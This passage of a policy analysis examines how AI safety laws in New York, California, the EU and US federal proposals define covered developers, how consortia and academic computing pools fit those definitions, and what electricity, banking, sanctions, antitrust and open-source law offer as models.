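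Spending is closer to the activity that matters, but members of a joint project often contribute things and people instead of money. Suppose a member lends the 10,000 GB300 chips for the example's run, which takes about 52 million chip-hours. The loan is worth 208 million dollars at a rental price of 4 dollars per chip-hour, and 104 million at 2 dollars. If the member already owns the chips and counts only electricity, the cost is about 8 million dollars, at 2 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Salaries raise the same problem, since a university pays its professors whether or not they work on the model. A spending test for groups needs to value chips at the market rent and staff at a share of their pay, and to count each contribution once.

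If compute were the only trigger, the worst errors would involve harmless academic work. For example, a public consortium that trained a very large model on historical newspapers might have the same duties as a company whose model can write attack software.

| Test | Groups it wrongly misses | Groups it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Consortia that live on dues, grants or capital | A university project whose parent earns billions from hospitals |
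| Common control | Equal partners, and laboratories that depend on a minority investor | A small laboratory whose rich majority owner takes no part in its work |
| Training compute | Groups that distil a large model or rely on computing at run time | Large academic runs that produce weak or harmless models |
| Spending | Projects with donated chips and seconded staff | Groups that spend heavily on many small models |
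| Capability | Groups that test late, badly or not at all | Models that do well on a test but are hard to misuse in practice |
| Number of users | Closed groups | Popular but weak models |

### Combining the tests

Every test makes mistakes, so most proposals combine two or more, and it matters whether a developer must meet all of them or just one. If a developer must meet both tests, the law misses every group that either test misses, but wrongly covers only those that both wrongly cover. If meeting either test is enough, the law misses fewer groups but wrongly covers more. A consortium without revenue escapes the heavier duties in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act because those duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a financial test. Anthropic's proposal closes part of that gap by letting developers meet the financial test through either revenue or spending.

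*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would also cover only developers that meet two conditions. A developer must both have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would then have to publish a safety framework that meets federal standards, and government examiners would check its work. Because the blueprint has no revenue test, the company in the five-firm example would be covered after three months of spending. ARI also counts internal use as deployment, so the five firms couldn't avoid duties by keeping the model to themselves.

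The money test exempts a team that gets free computing on a public machine. This corrects the worst flaw in how a compute test treats universities, but the team would be exempt even if its model were dangerous. ARI proposes no rule on affiliates or joint ventures, which leaves two gaps. First, if the firms sign a contract instead of founding a company, each stays below both thresholds, spending 80 million dollars a year and training with 4 × 10^25 operations. Adding a sentence to the rule that counts all contributions to any one model together would close this gap. Second, if the company stops spending when the run ends, its total for the past year drops below 100 million dollars a little over nine months later, although its members may use the model for years. Keeping a developer covered for as long as anyone in the group runs the model would close this gap.

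ARI expects its compute threshold to become outdated, so the regulator would review it on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities, which Maldonado also wants. Until someone writes a workable definition, capability is more useful as a second stage. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results would help decide which safeguards they need. Bommasani and colleagues likewise accept compute at most as a cheap first filter. This design corrects the error about the harmless academic run, though it requires some testing. It also weakens developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because they must test before anyone knows what the model can do. It would still miss a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The EU partly addresses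 this with a panel of scientists who can alert the Commission to a model that the thresholds have missed.

Toner and Fist describe a related choice. Officials can start with a narrow definition and add cases, or start with a broad one and exempt those who can show they behave responsibly. For groups, the broad definition seems better. A consortium knows its own structure, funding and test results, and can explain why it should be exempt. Officials who start with a narrow definition have to discover an unfamiliar group before they can add it.

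Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another mixed approach, which they call a sensible intermediate step. The law would cover any developer that had trained at least one very large model, but its duties would extend to everything it did, including its security and its handling of other models. This would keep the strongest part of their case while dropping the spending test, the part that works worst for groups. A consortium would be covered because of its training run, and its duties would extend to the member with the weak security. Lawmakers would still have to decide how far the duties extend into each member's other business. A car maker that holds a tenth of a joint model shouldn't have to open all its research to AI examiners.

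*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, began with the complaint that the public couldn't see who might be responsible for the technology's benefits and risks. Hadfield calls what is missing "legibility", meaning that the state knows what exists and whom to ask about it. The three suggested a threshold just above the largest model then available, to mark the point beyond which governments knew nothing, not as a claim about where danger begins.

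The errors of a compute test matter less if registration requires only a confidential description of the model, because a consortium that officials register needlessly loses just a few days' work. The law can then set a low compute threshold and ignore revenue, shareholdings and spending. The New York and Illinois registers lack this advantage because they cover only large developers.

Legibility is also a reason to treat groups differently. OpenEuroLLM works in the open, so a civil servant can learn almost everything about Prelude without a register. The same civil servant may know nothing about a closed group that shares weights among its members. Hadfield's reasoning implies that the closed group should register at a lower threshold than the open one, regardless of which has more money.

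However, Hadfield's way of enforcing registration fits closed groups badly, because it relies on commercial buyers and a group that trains for its own members has none. The duty to register would also fall on developers that want to deploy a model in the country. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it uses a model only internally, and thinks the answer depends on the risks. For consortia, the requirement to check probably has to cover internal use. Each member could check before it first ran the joint model, and so could any cloud company that ran it on a member's behalf.

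## How do other regulated fields treat cooperatives and joint ventures?

Legislators have written rules for groups of legally separate organisations in electricity, banking, export control, joint research and open-source software. Some apply based on what the group does, some on who owns it, and several on both. Most have been in force long enough to have a track record, although none was designed for something that members can copy as easily as model weights.

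### How financial regulators choose

Financial regulators have long argued about a similar choice, whether to regulate firms or activities. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), say the debate uses its terms loosely. They define an activity-based rule as one that limits a single activity regardless of what else the firm does. An example is a cap on how much a lender may advance against the value of a house. They define an entity-based rule as one that limits a combination of activities inside one firm. The standard example is a bank's minimum capital requirement, because it ties how the bank funds itself to how much risk it takes when it lends.

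They favor an activity-based rule if the breakdown of the activity would itself cause a crisis and officials can control the activity without looking at the rest of the firm. They favor an entity-based rule if the danger is that a firm will fail because of how its activities combine, for instance because it borrows for a week and lends for thirty years. Regulators can also use both, as when they cap home loans and set capital requirements for the banks that make them.

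Neither category is defined by ownership. An entity-based rule in this sense is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's review of a whole developer than to a revenue threshold that includes affiliates' revenue.

For AI, the rule favours an activity-based duty to guard weights, because stolen weights are dangerous whatever else their holder does. It favours an entity-based duty when the danger comes from a combination, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of models that do the most harm together. A bank examiner can read one balance sheet, but if two members of a consortium each held one of those models, an examiner would not find the combination in either member's files.

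Borio and colleagues discuss a closer case, that of large technology companies offering payments or other financial services. Such a company may need to put its financial business into designated subsidiaries, so that financial rules don't spread to its search engine or shop. Similarly, a car maker with a tenth of a joint AI model could have the joint company hold the model and employ the people who work on it. Examiners would then have less reason to look into the car maker's other research. But regulators must also keep trouble at the parent from damaging the subsidiary. In a consortium, that would probably mean barring members from keeping their own copies of the weights, even though many join to get one.

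The three economists also criticise the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The failure of a company that dominates a payment market would do more damage than a small rival's, so stricter standards for it make sense. By the same reasoning, a group with two hundred copies of its weights could face stricter security rules than a developer with one. *Fintech regulation* (2021), an earlier paper from the same bank, argues for relying more on entity-based rules, because officials have little room to make requirements more uniform without sacrificing more important goals. Both papers concern finance, where officials can measure capital and liquidity, whereas AI regulators have no agreed ratio for judging whether a developer is safe.

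### Electric cooperatives

A US electric cooperative is a utility that its customers own. The Federal Power Act exempts most cooperatives from price regulation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) but holds them to the same grid safety standards as other utilities.

The exemption is in section 201(f), in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*. It covers a cooperative that receives federal rural electrification loans or sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. That sales limit is generous, equal to a constant 457 megawatts, which could run more than 200,000 GB300 chips at 2 kilowatts each. Financing and size therefore matter as well as ownership, but a company wholly owned by exempt bodies is exempt regardless of its financing or sales.

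FERC's general counsel told Congress in 2008 that the commission fully regulated only 15 of more than 900 cooperatives (Marlette 2008, *Statement of Cynthia A. Marlette*). The commission had to find that wholesale prices for those 15 were just and reasonable.

Section 215, by contrast, applies to all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and FERC approves them. Marlette counted 94 standards in 2008. Either body can impose penalties.

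The usual argument for leaving an electric cooperative's prices alone is that its customers elect the board and can replace one that overcharges them. They have much less reason to protect people in the next state, who could lose power if the cooperative neglected its lines. So ownership can justify excusing a group from duties that protect its owners, but it is a poor reason to excuse duties that protect outsiders. An AI law could make the same distinction. It could let consortium members look after themselves on price, documentation and model quality, but still require the consortium to secure its weights, because the victims of a hospital attack that used stolen weights would have had no say in how the consortium was run.

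The broad wording of section 215 covers even federal bodies. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2011) upheld the commission's decision that the Army Corps of Engineers' Tulsa district must meet the standards, as must any other federal body that uses, owns or operates the system. In a later case, Judge Srinivasan, writing for the court, accepted that the section covers the United States but ruled that FERC couldn't fine a federal agency. A legislature that wants to cover public bodies therefore needs to say separately whether regulators can fine them.

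It has been easier for a cooperative to change its own status under the ownership test. Tri-State is a cooperative that supplies wholesale power to 42 member utilities, according to FERC (2020). It sold far more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year but was exempt from FERC rate regulation because exempt bodies owned all of it. In 2019, while some members were disputing the price of leaving, Tri-State wanted FERC to regulate its rates. It admitted a gas company as a member, which ended its exemption even though its power plants and lines had not changed.

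Two smaller features of electricity law would also suit AI groups. Under section 201(b)(2), a utility that obeys a reliability order doesn't thereby come under FERC's jurisdiction for any other purpose. A consortium that sees registration as the first step towards heavier duties would want the same protection. Second, a cooperative that sends power over a regulated utility's lines must offer the use of its own lines in return, unless it obtains a waiver, as about 40 had done by 2008. A computing centre could similarly give computing time to an otherwise exempt group only if the group agreed to report large training runs.

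Exempt utilities also trade with each other. The CFTC's 2012 *Proposal To Exempt Certain Transactions Involving Not-for-Profit Electric Utilities* would have exempted certain trades between them from the derivatives laws while keeping conditions on fraud, manipulation and record-keeping. AI rules could similarly let consortium members transfer model weights to each other without filing a release report, provided they record every copy.

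The comparison with AI is weakest on visibility. A cooperative has to connect to a grid run by others, who notice when it causes trouble, but a group can train a model without connecting to anything a regulator watches. Utilities had also followed voluntary standards for decades before Congress made them compulsory, and AI developers have nothing as settled.

### Bank shareholders

Ten people who each buy 4 per cent of a bank can control it if they act together, just as one person with 40 per cent can, so US law counts their shares as one holding. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank, alone or in concert with others, must tell the regulator in advance, and the regulator can forbid the purchase.

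The Federal Reserve's version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions requiring prior notice*, requires 60 days' notice before anyone acquires control of a bank. A person or group that will hold 25 per cent or more of any class of the bank's voting shares has control. For a holding from 10 per cent up to 25 per cent, the Federal Reserve presumes control if the bank has registered its securities under federal law or if nobody else will hold a larger share.

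People act in concert if they knowingly take part in a joint activity, or in parallel action, towards the common goal of acquiring control. They don't need an express agreement. Because intentions are hard to prove, the Federal Reserve presumes concert between:

- a company and its controlling shareholder, partner, trustee or manager, if both own shares in the bank;
- a person and their immediate family, which includes grandparents and in-laws;
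- companies under common control;
- parties to any arrangement, written or not, about buying, voting or transferring control of the shares;
- people who file jointly under the securities laws;
- a person and any trust for which they are trustee.

Anyone who disagrees can try to rebut the presumption in writing or, if appropriate, at an informal meeting.

*Acquisition of Control of a State Member Bank, Bank Holding Company* (Greenlee and Knestout, 2019) traces the act partly to a series of Texas bank failures in the 1970s. Speculators had bought banks with borrowed money and drained the banks' funds. At the time, officials could review a purchase by a company but not by an individual or a group of individuals.

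The Federal Reserve opposed the act at first, and told Congress in 1981 that the process was cumbersome, expensive and slow. By then it had disapproved only two acquisitions. It presumed that the act had also discouraged unfit buyers. That may be true, but it is almost impossible to check. Proving that people acted in concert can take a long time when they contest it. Greenlee and Knestout describe enforcement actions, lasting from 1999 to 2005, against Carl Thomas and 36 others over one bank, First Western. Many settled, but Thomas and 17 others took the case to a hearing and lost.

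The presumptions also apply to people who have no plan to control anything. *Clear as Mud?* (2020), a guide by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, gives the example of two grandparents, two parents, an aunt and two family trusts that each own 4 per cent of a bank holding company. Together they own 28 per cent and will probably have to file a notice. The firm has found the Federal Reserve accommodating when people break the rules by accident and then file promptly. Anyone who later joins an approved group also has to file a notice, according to Duane Morris' *Acting in Concert*.

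These rules would change the result in the five-firm example. Each firm owns 20 per cent of the company and nobody owns more, so officials would presume that each firm controls it. If the firms had also agreed how to vote, officials would presume that they were acting in concert and treat them as one holder with 100 per cent. If New York's AI act contained such presumptions, all 2 billion dollars of the firms' revenue would count, and the company would be a large developer unless the firms could rebut the presumptions.

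New York and Illinois borrowed the phrase "acting in concert" from bank law, but left out the goal bank law ties it to, which is control of a particular bank. Because the AI acts specify no goal, a court would have to decide whether the firms must act together in training a model, in using it or merely in founding a company.

Bank law can fill only some of the gaps in AI rules. It counts voting shares, and a consortium formed by contract has none, so an AI law would have to add up computing power or money instead. A bank's regulator also knows about the bank before anyone tries to buy it, whereas a group may finish a model before any official has heard of the project. If somebody buys a bank unlawfully, the regulator can seek an order to sell the shares, but no order can reliably undo the copying of model weights.

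### Sanctions and export control

Someone under US sanctions might try to keep trading through a company. To prevent this, the *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Americans generally can't do business with a blocked company, even if it isn't named on any sanctions list.

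Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains that OFAC's 2014 guidance reversed its earlier position and began adding together the stakes of separate blocked owners, so two blocked persons with 25 per cent each are now enough to block a company. Blocking also passes down a chain of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of one company, which owns half of another, both companies are blocked, although the person's economic share of the second is only a quarter.

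The Commerce Department's version applies mainly to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with many American goods. These restrictions used to cover a separately incorporated subsidiary only if officials listed it by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives two reasons for changing this: listed organisations could set up new companies to get around the restrictions, and officials had to keep issuing rules to add those companies one at a time.

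The bureau's affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least half. Exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defence. An exporter that can't work out who owns a customer must settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. Shared directors or a large minority stake don't bring a company under the rule, but they are warning signs that call for further checks.

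The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026. Four days before that date, the bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China, in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China its limits on rare earth exports. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the rule's eventual start may depend on trade diplomacy as much as on compliance policy. The rule remains suspended in December 2026, and its six weeks in operation provide little evidence of how well it works.

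The 50 per cent rules add up owners' shares to extend a status the owners already have, while bank law can find control in a group whose members each hold too little to be covered alone. Suppose three large AI developers each own 20 per cent of a joint company. An AI law with a 50 per cent rule could treat that company as a large developer from its first day, even without revenue. The rule would not apply if five car makers each owned 20 per cent, because none of them is a large developer. Presumptions like those in banking would cover the car makers.

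A fixed ownership percentage saves officials from arguing about who really controls a company, but it is easy to avoid. If large developers keep 49 per cent of a venture and a friendly investment fund takes 51, the rule doesn't apply, even if the developers run the project. The comparison with AI is also limited because sanctions target people the government has already named, and banks and exporters do much of the enforcement by refusing to deal with them. An AI regulator mostly wants to know who is responsible for a model, and would first need a list of large developers. New York's and Illinois's registers might supply one from 2027.

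### Research joint ventures

Competitors who do research together risk an antitrust lawsuit, and a successful plaintiff in the United States can normally collect three times its actual loss. Congress reduced this risk in 1984, when it feared that American chip makers were falling behind Japanese ones, by passing what is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It extended the law to joint production in 1993.

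The act protects joint ventures in two ways. Courts must weigh a venture's actual effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. Members can also limit a plaintiff's damages to its actual loss if they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notice names the members and describes the venture's nature and aims. Officials publish a summary, and the members must report later changes in membership to keep the limit on damages. Filing is voluntary, so a venture discloses this information only if its members want that limit.

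Hundreds of ventures have filed, so the public can see who is doing research with whom. It is harder to tell whether the act led to more research or only protected projects that would have gone ahead anyway. A consortium that develops an AI model could use the act today, but its notice wouldn't have to mention training compute, weights or safety.

In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed exempting organisations from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance only to deal with listed AI dangers (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). These dangers include AI that helps people build biological weapons, escapes control or is open to theft. Assistance includes hardware, data and staff. Organisations that agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI would also have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission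 in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the planned limits.

These notices would be confidential, unlike those of research ventures. An organisation that relied on the exemption would have to prove its good faith, and only an insubstantial part of the shared material could serve another purpose. The five firms therefore couldn't use it to protect a project whose main aim is a model for their own businesses. Latta expressly rules out price-fixing only for exchanges of information, not for agreements to limit training or release, which are the ones rivals might use to produce less. Officials could still ask a court to stop an exchange or an agreement if the parties acted in bad faith.

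This kind of bargain works only if the group wants what the state offers. Research ventures file because they face a real threat of triple antitrust damages. A consortium below the AI thresholds has no heavy duties to escape, so it has little reason to file, and a group with something to hide would be the least likely to do so. Antitrust officials are also not well placed to judge whether a claimed AI danger is real, so an AI regulator should receive the notice too.

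### Open-source foundations

Many commercial products contain software that volunteers wrote, often with the support of a foundation that pays for servers and coordinates security fixes. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in 2022, might have given some of these foundations the same duties as a manufacturer. After the foundations protested, legislators added a category with lighter duties, called the "open-source software steward", to the final act in 2024.

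A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support for developing particular free and open-source products meant for commercial use and keeps those products viable. Whether a foundation counts as a steward depends mostly on what it does for the software and whether it acts as the manufacturer.

Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy and to cooperate with authorities on request. To the extent that the steward takes part in development, it must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides to developers. It doesn't have to certify the product, and authorities can't fine it under the act. A company that builds the software into a product it sells has a manufacturer's full duties for that product. Under the 2024 act's timetable, reporting began on 11 September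 2026 and the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, so the new class has almost no record yet.

A similar class would appeal to a group such as OpenEuroLLM, which gives its model away and expects others to build products with it. It might also suit whoever operates the validator in an internet training run. But while careful users will install a software foundation's repairs, people who want a model's dangerous ability can keep the old weights after a consortium publishes safer ones.

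Europe's division of labour also assumes that the foundation's software reaches the public through a manufacturer, which checks the software it uses. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it directly, including someone who means to misuse it. A steward must also be a legal person, so a network of peers without an organisation couldn't become one.

### What an AI law could borrow

If legislators copied each rule into AI law, the five-firm company would fare as follows.

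| Rule to copy | Effect on the five-firm company |
|---|---|
| Electricity: safety standards for everyone | It must protect the weights and report incidents, whatever it earns |
| Banking: presumptions of control and concert | The firms' $2 billion of revenue counts, unless they rebut the presumptions |
| Sanctions: the 50 per cent rule | None, unless large developers own half of it |
| Research ventures: notice in return for relief | Lighter liability if it names its members and aims |
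| Open source: the steward class | None, because the firms keep the model for their own businesses |

Exempting a group from some duties but not others takes little drafting. Congress did this in electricity law by listing the sections that apply despite the general exemption. An AI law could exempt some groups from costly duties based on size or ownership, while stating that they must still report incidents and meet security requirements.

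**Adding up coordinated actors** needs more care, because the law must define what they are coordinating. For AI, the law could cover people who knowingly contribute computing power, money, data or staff to a common plan to train or run a particular model. Officials would presume such a plan if the contributors have agreed on who controls the model or receives the weights. A cloud company that only rents out chips could rebut the presumption by showing that it sells to anyone on ordinary terms and has no say in the project. The law should add up the contributors' operations as well as their revenue.

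**Notice in exchange for relief** would work better alongside such a presumption. A group that named its members, its lead and every holder of the weights could file one set of reports, and its other members would be liable only if the lead failed to comply. If a group didn't give notice, each member would be responsible for every duty. Even a consortium with no interest in antitrust protection would have a reason to give notice. This would mainly help with groups that have something to lose, since anonymous peers might ignore both the relief and the liability.

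A lighter regulatory class needs an upper limit. Without one, the five firms could set up a non-profit foundation, publish an older model through it and claim lighter treatment for their new model too. The law could prevent this by granting lighter treatment to one model at a time, only while its weights are public and only if tests find no severely dangerous ability. Tri-State changed its regulator by adding just one member, and a group with a billion-dollar model would have at least as much reason to choose its legal form with regulation in mind.

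## Should public and academic pools be exempt?

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, but it exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute unconditionally (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426*, 2026). The act would therefore apply to a Columbia laboratory that trained a very large model to sell, but not to Empire AI if it did the same.

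### Whom New York exempts

Seven institutions founded Empire AI: the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, New York University and the Flatiron Institute, which belongs to a private foundation. The Icahn School of Medicine, Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester have since joined, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

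The exemption doesn't mention these members. It takes its definitions from the New York Legislature's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), which defines the consortium as the not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the institute, and the institute as a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo. A member's own work therefore seems to be exempt only under the university exemption. The Flatiron Institute isn't a university, so it would probably be a frontier developer if its staff trained a model above the threshold on Empire AI's machines.

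Even a university might not fit the exemption's wording. Historians who train a huge language model on old newspapers are doing academic research, but perhaps not research "regarding" AI models. State universities may not need the exemption. The New York State Legislature ended its list of "persons" with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies aren't persons under the act. The state university system could then be outside the act, while Columbia, a private university, would have to rely on the exemption.

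A company can probably get access to Empire AI's computers. The consortium's terms of July 2025 require project leaders and users to belong to a member institution and live in the United States, but its executive director can make exceptions. The state evidently expects companies to take part, because the New York Legislature's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) requires an annual report, starting in May 2027, listing the institute's private-sector partners and the number of small businesses with access to the supercomputer.

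A company that trained its own model at Buffalo would not be exempt just because it used the institute, since it would still be the person who trained the model. Its lawyers could argue that the institute is a facility, and that exempting a facility achieves nothing unless the exemption covers the work done there. But a court would more likely conclude that the legislators wanted to protect one organisation under both of its names.

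The company has a better chance of avoiding the act's requirements if a professor trains the model and then hands over the weights. The university is exempt while it does research, and the company used none of the computing power that produced the model, so on the more convincing reading of the act it isn't a frontier developer. Empire AI claims no rights in a project's data, though the university's own policies may restrict the transfer. If the university trained the model for the company's product from the start, an official could argue that this wasn't academic research, or that the two acted in concert and together are not an accredited college.

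### California's unfunded pool

California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. Legislators narrowed the bill repeatedly before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists late exemptions for lawful federal activity and already public information, among other things, but none for universities.

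The same act provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The text on Counsel Stack calls for a 14-member consortium, appointed by state officials and legislative leaders, to design the cluster and recommend how to choose its users and projects. CalCompute would have no obligations under SB 53 if it only supplied computing time. A university team that used it to train a model with more than 10^26 operations could be a frontier developer, but SB 53 doesn't define "person", so it is unclear whether a state university counts as one.

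This part of the act still has no money because CalCompute was missing from the state budget after a review in May 2026. An independent group then set up a consortium with the Government Operations Agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). It includes researchers from seven Californian universities. Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding* shows that the group sought donations to write the report that SB 53 requires by 1 January 2027. Since nobody appointed the consortium's members as the act prescribes, legislators will probably treat the report as advice.

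The agency published its own recommendations on 16 November. It wants CalCompute to be publicly owned and to give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU has no exemption for academic pools beyond its narrow exclusions for research. It relaxes its rules for any provider, university or company, that publishes a model under a free and open licence. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that such a provider needn't prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

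The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. It may require them to credit the developer and include proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require large users to get a separate licence. A university that published its model for research only would therefore lose the exemption, while a company that published the same model without that restriction would keep it.

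Charging money can end the exemption even when the licence is open. Signs of monetisation, according to the European Commission, include selling commercial licences alongside a free academic one, charging for hosted access and making users pay for security updates. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access can also count. A consortium may sell optional support if the model and its main functions remain free, but it would risk losing the exemption if it offered the model only through a paid service, even if the fees just covered electricity.

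The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Publication can partly replace documentation because outsiders can examine the model themselves, but it doesn't make a very capable model less dangerous, and the provider can't take back the copies. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude should qualify for the exemption as long as the consortium's members don't charge for it. EUROPA would lose the exemption if its planned model passed 10^25 operations, unless the Commission accepted that the model posed no systemic risk.

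### The case for an exemption

Universities have fewer compliance lawyers than Google, but reporting would add less than a tenth of one per cent to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. Cost figures for academic developers are scarce, so the best guide is the Commerce Department's estimate for its abandoned 2024 reporting rule, of about 330 hours a year for each company. At 100 dollars an hour, that is 33,000 dollars. The training run would take about 26 million chip-hours on Nvidia's GB300s, which would cost 52 million dollars at a rental price of 2 dollars an hour.

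The heavier duties cost more. A large developer in New York must cover ten topics in its safety framework, review it every year and help pay for the office that supervises the developer. Three full-time staff at 200,000 dollars each would add a little over 1 per cent to the cost of the run. If the office spent 5 million dollars a year and divided the bill equally among ten developers, each would owe another 500,000 dollars. These rough illustrations suggest that any project large enough to be covered could afford to comply. The money might still be hard to find if a project got its chips free and had only a small grant for salaries.

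A better argument for exemption is that the revenue test counts hospital income. New York's state university system has five hospitals and spent nearly 1.5 billion dollars on research in the 2025 fiscal year, so its revenue must be far above the 500 million dollar threshold. If the act applied to it, one laboratory that passed the compute threshold would make the whole system a large frontier developer. That justifies leaving hospital revenue out of the calculation, but not excusing the laboratory from reporting an accident.

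Most academic projects also use very little compute. If the 300 projects waiting for Empire AI's Beta shared its 288 chips equally, each would have about one. Even at the GB300 rate, one chip performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, or about 1/3,000 of New York's threshold.

Supporters also want to spread access to AI. Empire AI complains that large technology companies are cornering the market in computing power, and Daniel Romo, who directs the Californian consortium, told StateScoop that the technology needs some democracy. If only a few companies can train or examine advanced models, the public has to rely on what those companies disclose. This is a strong argument for public computing, but it is weaker as an argument for exempting it from safety rules. CalCompute stalled because the state left it out of the budget, and Empire AI built two machines before its exemption took effect.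 Researchers who test somebody else's model also don't normally become frontier developers by doing so.

Public pools are also more open than companies. Empire AI publishes each project's title, abstract and lead researcher, and requires a final report. An official can therefore learn a good deal without using the RAISE Act. The state's yearly report will cover jobs, investment and partners, but the law doesn't require it to mention training compute or the security of model weights.

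### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Some of the universities that benefit from New York's exemption belonged to a group that campaigned against the act. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reports that the AI Alliance probably spent between 17,000 and 25,000 dollars on advertisements warning that the act would stifle job growth. The advertisements began on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people. The AI Alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as Cornell and New York University, which both belong to Empire AI.

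Field asked nine of the universities and engineering schools in the alliance whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern University replied, and it gave no comment before publication. Membership in a broad association is weak evidence that a university supported the advertisements or even knew about them.

The bill that the campaign opposed was tougher than the final act. The bill would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The AI Alliance argued that developers of open models can't foresee or prevent every misuse, so they can't judge whether a risk is unreasonable. It also argued that developers couldn't feasibly report unauthorised use of published weights within 72 hours. In a letter to legislators, it called operation counts an outdated way to decide whom to regulate.

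The universities already had a research exemption in that bill. The alliance argued that the exemption would not be enough, because company laboratories might stop working with New York universities to avoid legal risk. It also objected that the exemption ignored the dangers of models that academics produce. This is a fair point, but it is at least as good a reason to cover universities as to drop the bill.

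Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also based the heavier duties on the developer's revenue instead of computing costs, which made the exemption more valuable to a university with hospital revenue.

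The advertisements probably had little to do with these changes. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta focused their New York spending on bills like this one, and the San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar campaign in New York and California. The sums grew after the act became law. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) reports that by June 2026, a group funded by technology investors had spent $7.6 million against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his race for Congress, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent over $10 million supporting him.

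### The case against

The small size of most academic projects is a poor reason to exempt them, because a project below every threshold has few or no obligations anyway. In New York, the exemption will make no difference to the 300 projects waiting for Beta. It would matter for the first academic model above 10^26 operations, which is the kind of model the act is meant to cover.

A model trained on a public or academic pool would be as dangerous as a company's model with the same weights, but New York exempts Empire AI from its whole act, including incident reporting. If somebody stole an exempt model and used it to kill people, the organisation that trained it would have no duty under the act to tell the state. A worried researcher could still report the incident to the state's AI office, as any member of the public may, but New York's act, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers.

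Security at academic pools is a particular concern. Empire AI warned in its 2025 terms that its systems were suitable only for non-confidential data and did not meet the federal standard for sensitive government information. That level of security is reasonable for running climate models, but poor for storing the only copy of a model that could write attack software. The terms predate Beta, the newer machine, which may be better protected.

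Public pools are also growing, and they increasingly involve companies. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the national research pool has included more than 800 projects and 25 private partners since January 2024. Hochul's office says that new federal hubs are modeled on Empire AI. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some Californian colleges are designing products to rival ChatGPT. A university that offers such a product is using its machines for more than academic research.

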